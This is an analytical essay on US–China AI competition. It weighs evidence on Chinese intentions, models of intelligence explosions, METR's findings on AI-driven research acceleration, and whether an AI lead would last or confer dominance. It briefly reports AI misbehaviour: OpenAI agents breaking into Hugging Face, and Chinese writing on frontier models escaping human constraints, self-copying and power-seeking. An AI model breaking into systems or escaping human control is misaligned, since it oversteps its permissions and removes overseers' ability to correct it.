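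Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Transformer that the Party sees AI as a tool for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years or so. China's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in an article for the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper. Planners who see AI this way would care most about how widely factories use it.

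Chinese leaders see AI as a contest between countries. Yu (2026) writes in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately Grasping the Frontier of AI Development and the Competitive Landscape") that Xi Jinping has twice led Politburo study sessions on AI and treats speeding up its development as a strategic question for China. Yu heads a state research academy and published the article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal.

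The AI+ Initiative also includes much of what a country would need to race for AGI. The State Council wants breakthroughs in AI chips and in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, a national network linking data centres, and more long-term investment. China had already set up the third phase of its national chip fund in May 2024, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to invest in chipmaking and its supply chain. This support would leave China better equipped to race for superintelligence if its leaders later decided to. But it isn't enough to establish what the government is aiming for, because putting AI in every factory also takes a lot of chips.

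### No visible Manhattan Project

If the Chinese government were leading a race to superintelligence, it would probably concentrate the country's best chips and researchers in a few places. Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute. Chinese developers have instead produced nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited in Thorbecke (2026), *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a Bloomberg column. This spreads China's limited supply of chips thinly, which suggests that the government isn't trying to reach superintelligence first.

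The government also lets companies release their best models openly. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance"), notes that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai published the full weights of their leading models this summer. American labs can download and study them. If officials expected these models to lead soon to a decisive strategic advantage, they would have a strong reason to stop the releases. They could still do so later, and a sudden end to open releases would be a warning sign.

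Kyle Chan of Brookings told Transformer that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress: efficiency, adoption, and physical integration". He attributes this to Beijing's priorities and to the constraints on the industry. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, argues that betting everything on scaling wouldn't make sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less money. She sees China's strengths as its industry, its sector-specific data and its large supply of mid-level talent.

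If Ng is right, China's apparent restraint comes partly from a shortage of chips, and its government might focus less on adoption if it had enough of them.

### What Chinese companies want

Some Chinese companies talk about their AI goals much more like OpenAI than like the State Council. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive gave a keynote speech with the words "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" on a giant screen, according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. Amadori and colleagues cite an earlier Bloomberg report that he had made AGI the company's primary objective. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) have also said they want to build AGI, according to Transformer.

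Chinese labs also discuss recursive self-improvement openly. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but mostly haven't embraced the idea of superintelligence. Alibaba's speech is an obvious exception.

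Companies have other reasons to talk this way. NBC News reports that the speech helped push Alibaba's shares to historic levels, and ambitious goals also attract researchers. Spending is harder to fake than stated goals, and Chinese labs spend much less than American ones. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

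The American effort is mostly private too. If American companies' ambitions are enough to put the United States in a race, the same standard should apply to China. By that standard, several Chinese companies are in the race, with less money and fewer chips. But the evidence doesn't show the Chinese government directing them towards superintelligence.

### Robots and weapons

Some prominent Chinese scientists think true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. According to Transformer, they include Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. Zhu also doubts that scaling up language models will be enough to reach AGI.

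This makes Chinese robotics programmes hard to interpret. A robot that learns to sort parts in a warehouse is an ordinary industrial product, but Zhu and Yao might also see it as a step towards AGI. An American analyst who counts only large training runs could miss some Chinese AGI research. But treating every robot factory as part of a race to AGI would also be a mistake, because China has other reasons to build robots, including an ageing population and a huge manufacturing sector.

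The military evidence is also ambiguous. The State Council's AI+ Initiative calls for using AI in "maintaining and shaping national security", although most of the surrounding passage is about disaster response and policing. China's policy of military-civil fusion gives its armed forces a way to adopt commercial advances. None of this requires superintelligence, since an army can use ordinary AI to find targets or plan supply routes. A government can also want the best military AI without expecting any single breakthrough to decide the contest.

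### What Chinese scholars argue

In *China's AI Strategy*, an essay from September 2025, Di Dongsheng compares the American pursuit of a "singularity" to a Daoist search for immortality. Di, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often meets officials, thinks that the breakthrough may never come and that the American AI boom will collapse. He says China instead builds specialised systems for mines, ports and hospitals that earn money from the start.

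Di nevertheless wants China to win. He urges the government to use subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI, even at a loss. This is a race for market share, much like the one David Sacks described from the American side. A Chinese win would fit the weak version of the sole-superpower argument.

Huang Ping, a scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, sounds more alarmed. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game' China cannot afford to lose* (Laura Zhou, 2026) reports that Huang warned in July of an existential "knockout game" with the United States that could cost China its technological sovereignty. He wants the state to back open-source AI and to move basic research from universities, which he considers too bureaucratic, to leading technology companies. His criticism implies that China isn't yet organised to win. This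 is one academic's opinion, published on a think tank's social media account.

Su and Jia (2025) reject the comparison with the Cold War in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap"). They argue that treating AI like nuclear weapons hides differences between the technologies, and that treating the United States and China like the Cold War superpowers leaves out everyone else. Jiang Yuhao doubts that AI is delivering much outside the technology sector, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

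Chinese scholars disagree with each other, as American ones do. Americans can quote Huang to argue that China is racing, or Di's first few pages to argue that it isn't, but neither quotation is much evidence of what Xi has decided.

### The Qiushi essay and the fear of losing control

On 16 November 2026, Qing Yuan wrote in Qiushi that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints (*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, "How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing added that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website repeated the warning on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?", 2026).

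Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The phrase for "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The warning is only one sentence in a long list of dangers that includes faked recordings of politicians and attacks on water systems.

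Qing Yuan proposes setting red lines, keeping AI under human control and leaving companies room to experiment, but doesn't propose slowing down. Qiushi's website summarised these remedies in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Building a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System Together", 2026). In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets out of Control?", 2026) had similarly blamed lax American policy and rejected giving up AI.

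Chinese officials were worried about losing control of AI before the essay. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the concern to a safety framework from September 2024, which listed the risk of future AI copying itself, seeking power and competing with humans for control. A year later regulators added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". China already has binding rules for AI companies, and in August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said the country was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

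These statements show that the idea of runaway AI has reached the top of the Chinese state. They are weaker evidence that China won't race. An official who expects a sudden leap in machine intelligence has a reason to be careful, but also a reason to want China to get there first. Aschenbrenner, for example, thinks such a leap would be dangerous and still wants the US to win the race.

Some people quoted in the state media do favour going more slowly. The AI scientist Zeng Yi told the People's Daily (2026) that humanity must avoid an AI arms race and that it would be better to slow down slightly and make superintelligence safe.

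### What a secret programme would look like

All of this evidence is public, and a government racing for a decisive advantage might hide that it was racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* allows for this by saying that China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public".

| Evidence | What it can show | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
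| Published plans | What the leadership wants ministries and provinces to do | Any programme the leadership keeps secret |
| Company statements | What executives want investors, recruits and officials to believe | Work for the armed forces, and private doubts |
| Scholars' essays | Which ideas are circulating, sometimes close to officials | What the leadership has decided |
| Chips, data centres and power use | Whether someone is building on a large scale | A small programme, or one inside an ordinary company |
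| Publications and open models | Whether researchers are still sharing their work | Better models that a lab keeps to itself |

The absence of a secret programme from a published plan is almost no evidence against its existence, because its organisers would leave it out. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China has a secret superintelligence programme should still put the chance at about 20 per cent after finding no mention of superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative.

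Physical evidence is more useful. A large secret programme would take chips from companies such as Alibaba and need enormous amounts of electricity, so suppose that outsiders would notice one 70 per cent of the time and never raise false alarms. If they have noticed nothing, a 20 per cent initial chance that the programme exists falls to 0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or about 7 per cent. These numbers are invented, and smuggled chips make the real calculation harder, but the example shows why the lack of centralised compute matters more than the wording of any plan.

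Missing publications can also reveal a secret programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Chinese AI labs are still publishing papers and model weights.

A big secret programme therefore looks unlikely today. But the Chinese government could take over a private lab's chips and staff quite quickly, and Aschenbrenner always predicted that the Party would "wake up" to AGI at some point. Evidence that China isn't racing in 2026 doesn't rule out that it will be in 2028. It would be starting late, though, with far less compute than the United States.

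### Whether American race talk makes China race

If Chinese leaders come to believe that the United States will use superintelligence to dominate them, they will find it much harder to accept second place. Palladium's 2024 essay *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* argues that American rhetoric is creating a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in this way. Advocates of racing usually reply, as Mateusz reports, that China would race whatever the United States did. If they are right, American rhetoric does no harm because it doesn't change whether China races.

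The timing of China's plans gives the prophecy little support so far. An American commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, and the Trump administration declared a race for global dominance in July 2025. China's AI+ Initiative came out a month later and was about adoption. The State Council had probably written most of it already, but officials had several more months to change course before the Five-Year Plan, which mentions general AI only in a cautious phrase about exploring it. When Trump adopted the term "super intelligence" in September 2026, China's foreign ministry replied mildly that it "respects" the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

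American actions have probably influenced China more than American words. Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, after export controls had made the danger of that dependence obvious. The controls only partly explain this push for self-reliance, because China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before Biden's broad restrictions. The Straits Times reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger critical infrastructure. He called for stronger AI security, a defensive response to what these American models can do.

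Talk of a race has most clearly damaged trust. A participant at the 2025 conference in Shanghai said that Trump's plan made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. When American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke. That suspicion is understandable, since Amodei had spent years asking Washington to keep chips from China. Qing Yuan writes that export controls and exclusive groups of countries have damaged trust between the major powers and made it harder to cooperate on military AI.

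Chinese scholars also increasingly treat American pressure as permanent. In comments published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says both Trump administrations and the Biden administration regarded China as America's most important competitor in AI. An official in Beijing who expects the pressure to last has less reason to hold back in the hope that Washington will do the same. American talk of a race may therefore make China more likely to race, though it hasn't visibly led China to do so.

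## Whether a lead would last

The third premise of the sole-superpower argument is that the winner's lead would last. American models have led Chinese ones by only about seven months on average, so something would have to change for the premise to hold. Most people who accept it expect that change to be recursive self-improvement.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for world domination, in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought that whether one project could gain such a lead depended mainly on how fast AI improved. If AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it within days, two projects would be unlikely to make the jump at the same time, and the first would have no serious rival. If the jump took decades, competitors could copy, buy or steal what they needed, and several would probably make it too.

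The idea entered policy debates mostly under other names. In 2020 the House Armed Services Committee wanted the United States to win "the AI race", but Mateusz points out that people using the phrase then could have meant ordinary economic competition. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage", and Amodei wrote of "robust military superiority" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. That November, the US-China commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

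Mateusz distinguishes the claim that some possible AI system would give a state this kind of advantage from the claim that the United States could build such a system soon enough to justify the cost. These texts tend to merge the two. Bostrom's reasoning is about what is possible, but a government deciding what to spend next year also needs to know about timing.

### How months could become a lasting lead

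The mechanism goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". It would start when an AI lab's models could do most of its research. The lab would run thousands of copies, which would find better training methods faster than its human staff could. Each new model would arrive sooner and be a better researcher than the last. A lab that started this process seven months before its rival would progress much faster than the rival during those months.

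Many models of AI self-improvement use the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the AI's capability, t is time and k is a constant (Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). The exponent r describes how strongly better AI speeds up further progress.

If r is 1, growth is exponential and capability doubles at regular intervals. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve becomes vertical at a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, but the equation could fit for a while before growth hit some limit.

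In one version of the model, total compute is fixed and AI does all the research. Then r = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β. It may not be, because researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number usually less than doubles their output.

Suppose a follower moves along the same curve as the leader, seven months later. The delay stays the same, but the leader's advantage as a ratio shrinks if r is below 1, stays constant if r is 1, and keeps growing if r is above 1.

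### A worked illustration

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The illustration below uses that doubling time and a seven-month lag, but the rest is invented.

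If the doubling time stays constant, the leader's models can handle tasks about 3.8 times as long as the follower's (2^(7/3.6)). The table gives this ratio in three cases, assuming that any lab starts improving faster once it passes a certain threshold.

| Months after the leader passes the threshold | Doubling time stays at 3.6 months | Doubling time halves once, to 1.8 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before |
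| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 7 (the follower passes it) | 3.8 | 15 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 15 | 5.4 |
| 24 | 3.8 | 15 | 21 |
| 30 | 3.8 | 15 | 160 |

With a single halving, the leader completes almost four doublings in the seven months before the follower reaches the threshold, so its advantage rises to a factor of about 15. Then the follower speeds up too, and the ratio stops rising. When the follower's AI can do a one-week project, the leader's can do one that takes 15 weeks, but the follower's AI will be able to do that 15-week project seven months later.

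If each doubling takes less time than the last, the ratio between the leader and the follower grows without limit. In this model, a lead becomes permanent only if growth keeps accelerating or if the leader uses it to stop the follower, for instance by sabotaging its data centres.

The pattern in the right-hand column can't continue for ever, since it would require infinitely many doublings within three years. Ord argues that the limit is likely to be generation time, the time it takes to design and build a system that can then be used to design the next. However large the improvement in each generation, a singularity is impossible unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a model can't take less than a few weeks, the fastest period of growth will probably end when generation time reaches that minimum. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a technical paper on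 self-improving AI, adds that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one quicker, and that each new system may take more resources to check than the last.

Ord also describes a narrow class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, capability grows as an exponential of an exponential. The leader's advantage would also keep widening under that equation, so a lead could last without a singularity. The pace would still have to keep rising, and forecasters disagree about whether it will. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that disagreement over how METR's measure grows as AI improves can lead to "vastly different predictions".

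### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The strongest evidence that AI progress is speeding up comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI Researcher Changes Position"), a Chinese news report, gives METR's main figures. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's best models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year after it. METR estimates that the later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

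METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would be making progress roughly 1.7 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR is independent and had unusual access, so its conclusion still deserves weight.

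In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers how much help Anthropic's researchers are getting. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on training compute and methods. If compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double.

In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate at which a lab finds better methods is proportional to the square root of the product of its labour and experimental compute. To find them two to three times as fast with the same computers, the lab needs four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the lab would need around ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, though people aren't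 very good at judging how much faster they have become.

The same reasoning explains why the acceleration might not continue. New ideas keep getting harder to find, and Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, so AI has to provide more and more help just to keep progress at twice its old rate. If AI improves fast enough to more than offset this, progress will speed up again. Cotra thinks this could happen, and calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too.

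METR's findings changed some prominent forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, say that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers with no AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of the speed-up that METR's figures imply. The new forecast relies more on METR's report than on anything else, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence that research is accelerating.

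OpenAI's evidence is weaker but points the same way. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But it warned that its overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

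AI agents' success rates vary a lot from task to task in figures released in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of difficult coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. If people still have to do the difficult parts, the whole project can move only as fast as they do.

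Google's evidence conflicts with Anthropic's. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Six weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November.

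Both statements could be true, since AI can contribute to every model without making the models improve faster. The four releases in five weeks are also weak evidence of acceleration, because they offered different trade-offs between speed and depth. I give more weight to the October report, which measured the pace of progress, than to an executive's interview about new products.

METR's own data on public models doesn't clearly show acceleration either. In January METR (2026) estimated that task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so the trend looks slightly slower, although METR had changed its tasks in between. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration becomes clear only when researchers include Anthropic's unreleased models. That is plausible, but it means the public can't see the best evidence for acceleration.

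The tasks hardest to automate may matter most. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Choosing a research direction is harder to train for, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

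Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's measure greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. Naam compared task lengths at an 80 per cent success rate and found that estimates based on METR's method were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison includes little data from Anthropic, which has published less, so Anthropic could still be well ahead of the other two. Some of the tasks OpenAI's researchers gave their agents may also have been impossible.

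AI has probably made research at Anthropic substantially faster, and may have sped it up less at Google. A pace 1.9 times the old one is close to the case in the table where the doubling time halves once. METR would have to measure again in 2027 and find that the pace had risen further to justify the right-hand column.

### What shortens a lead

Other labs can often copy a new method within months. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without showing users the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Amodei wrote that R1 "essentially replicates" o1 and was probably very cheap to make once DeepSeek had a strong base model. He considered DeepSeek's earlier V3 model more innovative and expected labs in both countries to adopt its efficiency improvements, so publication helps the leader too.

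Falling costs also help a follower. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a lab that waits seven months can build an equally good model for about 45 per cent of the original price. But a lab with only a seventh of the leader's compute would have to wait about 17 months if its compute didn't grow. Chinese labs have lagged by much less than that, so they must also benefit from something else, such as concentrating their chips on a few large training runs or copying from rivals.

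Theft could suddenly shorten a lead. Stolen weights would give another country the finished model, and a stolen training recipe would help it build the next one. Lifland and colleagues think China will probably be able to steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the weights, if an American lab trains one soon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites researchers who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A country that stole a model would still need enough chips to run it on a large scale.

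Distillation works more slowly, because the follower needs many answers from the leader's model. It also stops working if the leader keeps its best models to itself. A lab in the middle of an intelligence explosion might use its new models for research rather than sell access to them.

People also carry knowledge between labs. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders were among the first to document scaling laws when they worked at OpenAI, and they took what they knew with them. Moves like this have done more to narrow the gaps between American labs than to help Chinese ones. But a Chinese researcher who returns home from California takes much practical knowledge that never appears in papers, including which experiments failed.

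If these forces get stronger as progress speeds up, they can cancel the effect of acceleration. In the table, halving the doubling time once raises the leader's advantage to 15. If the lag also halves, to three and a half months, the advantage falls back to 3.8.

### What prolongs a lead

Compute matters even more when AI does the research, because the same chips run both the AI researchers and their experiments. In Cotra's simple model, a lab with a seventh of the leader's compute would have a seventh of the AI labour and experiments. If AI did nearly all the work, the lab would find new methods only a seventh as fast, even if its AI models were as good as the leader's. The real gap in speed is probably smaller, because extra researchers duplicate each other's work and the lab could copy some of the leader's discoveries.

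This weakens the illustration's assumption that both sides follow the same curve. Suppose the follower's capability doubles every 4.3 months instead of every 3.6. After two years, the lag would grow from seven months to about 11, and the leader's advantage from 3.8 times to about eight times, without any acceleration. A lasting chip shortage could therefore turn a short lead into a long one, provided the follower couldn't make up the difference by copying.

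Export controls are meant to create such a shortage. Amodei's defence of them depends on scale. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. Some were legal, some had arrived before Washington banned them, and some were probably smuggled. Amodei never expected the controls to stop purchases of that size. He thinks $100 billion of chips would be much harder to hide, and that smuggling a million chips might be physically difficult. His argument holds as long as the best AI needs millions of chips, but as costs fall, any given level of capability will eventually require fewer of them. China's push to make its own chips could also shorten the lead in the long run.

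Secrecy prolongs a lead by making the follower repeat the work. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that knowing how it got faster would help its rivals do the same. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible because they also keep the public and Congress from seeing how quickly a potentially dangerous process is moving.

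### How long earlier monopolies lasted

Governments and companies have often tried to keep an important technology to themselves. These are well-known examples, not a representative sample, but they vary widely.

| Technology | First country | A rival that followed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water-powered cotton spinning | Britain, 1771 | United States, 1790 | 19 years |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
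| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 years |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Stealth combat aircraft in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years |

Britain tried to protect its textile industry with an early form of export control, banning the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of the skilled workers who built it. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, memorized the design and sailed to America anyway in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island.

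The short gaps mostly come from cases where the rival was already working on the same technology. The United States had a satellite programme before Sputnik, and the Soviet Union had begun its bomb project during the war. China's leading AI labs are already developing the same kind of models as their American rivals, so their models are unlikely to fall decades behind unless something slows the labs down.

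Stealth aircraft took longer to copy because the idea was only a small part of the job. A rival also had to master the materials, shaping and manufacturing. The machines that print the most advanced chips are also hard to copy, because they depend on thousands of specialised parts and on skills that engineers learn by building the machines. ASML shipped its first pre-production models using extreme ultraviolet light in 2010, and 15 years later no other company was selling machines of this kind.

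An AI model is much easier to copy than either, because its weights are a file that fits on a few hard drives. The chips that train and run it are harder to copy, like stealth aircraft. History therefore gives more reason to expect a long American lead in chips than in models. But none of the technologies in the table could do the research needed to develop its successor. If AI can, and that research requires more and more chips, the country that leads in chips may also be able to keep its lead in models.

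## Whether an AI lead would make one country dominant

The fourth premise of the sole-superpower argument is that if China took the lead in AI and kept it for many years, it could dominate every other state, including a United States with nuclear weapons. China might do that by growing far richer than everyone else, building a much stronger military, or finding a way to disarm its nuclear rivals.

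### What a sole superpower needs

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century* (2016), the Dartmouth political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth judge whether a state is a superpower by its military, economic and technological capacity. They measure each separately because a state strong in only one has fewer ways of getting what it wants.

The military part of superpower status depends on what the scholar Barry Posen calls "command of the commons", meaning control of the open sea, space and the air above 15,000 feet. This requires aircraft carriers, attack submarines, satellites, transport aircraft and foreign bases, along with people who can make them all work together. A country can't acquire these quickly, even with enough money. Brooks and Wohlforth report that a combat aircraft takes 15 to 20 years to get from research to production. They also report that the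 United States spent $8.7 trillion on defence between 2000 and 2014, while China spent $1.5 trillion.

In 2016 Brooks and Wohlforth called China an "emerging potential superpower", with nearly enough wealth to try for superpower status but not enough technology. Their figures are now old. China had one aircraft carrier in 2014 and has three today, and its technology has improved enormously. But their 2023 article, *The Myth of Multipolarity*, still placed the United States safely at the top, though less dominant than 20 years earlier. A reply, *The End of the American Era*, agreed that America was the most powerful country but denied that the world was still unipolar.

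That dispute is about whether China has become a second superpower. Ending the United States' status as one would be much harder. The Soviet Union was a superpower in the first half of the Cold War with an economy only around half the size of America's, so by that precedent the United States could fall to half of China's output and remain a superpower.

China's location would also make dominance harder to achieve. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, in the *Introduction* to a book on unipolarity, list geography among America's advantages. Two oceans separate the United States from the other major powers, while China has Japan and nuclear-armed Russia and India nearby. Countries usually worry more about a strong neighbour than about a strong country far away, so a Chinese bid for dominance would probably meet more local resistance than America's did.

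### Outgrowing the rest of the world

China could become dominant without attacking anyone if its economy grew large enough. The research group Forethought examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a paper it describes as speculative.

Today, countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep their relative sizes. AGI and robots could change this, because a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Forethought models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. In this model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the larger economy always grows faster.

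The table applies the equation to two trading blocs that start with 60 and 40 units of output. Like the accelerating case of Ord's equation, this one eventually reaches infinity, so it could hold only up to some point.

| Share of the time to infinite output that has passed | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
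| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller bloc nearly triples its output but still ends up with almost none of the total. This effect requires AGI to speed up growth a great deal, which most economists don't expect, as Forethought acknowledges.

Trade makes it harder for one country to get far ahead of the rest. Countries that trade freely behave like one large economy, so a single country would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others together. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and calculates that a similar rise would give America about 70 per cent. If China starts with a fifth, the same calculation gives it about two-thirds. I find the comparison weak, because Britain started from a tiny share and produced only about a tenth of the world's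 output at its peak.

The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of the world's economic output, so China would have to overtake that coalition or break it up to become dominant.

Forethought considers the spread of technology the strongest objection to the idea that an AI lead would make one country dominant. An AI company earns the most by selling its services to people who already have factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. An American superintelligence might show German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and Germany would then own those robots. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

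China would have to reverse its current policy to hoard its AI technology. Chinese companies give away their model weights, and Beijing wants the world to use Chinese AI. Hoarding might help China pull ahead of other countries, but China would give up the foreign customers who are supposed to bring it influence.

A country might make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have resources that nobody else could match. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of those resources. Rivals would also have good reason to stop it, but Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis.

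### Who gained from earlier industrial revolutions

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that countries become powerful by inventing a technology first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding tests two explanations of how industrial revolutions change the balance of power. The usual explanation is that a country dominates a new industry and takes the profits before its rivals catch up. Ding argues instead that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that improve work in many industries. On this account, the gains arrive slowly and go to the country that trains enough ordinary engineers to use the technology widely.

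The first of Ding's three main historical cases is Britain's rise during the original Industrial Revolution. Ding gives more weight to the spread of iron machinery than to the cotton industry, which many accounts credit. France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair machines.

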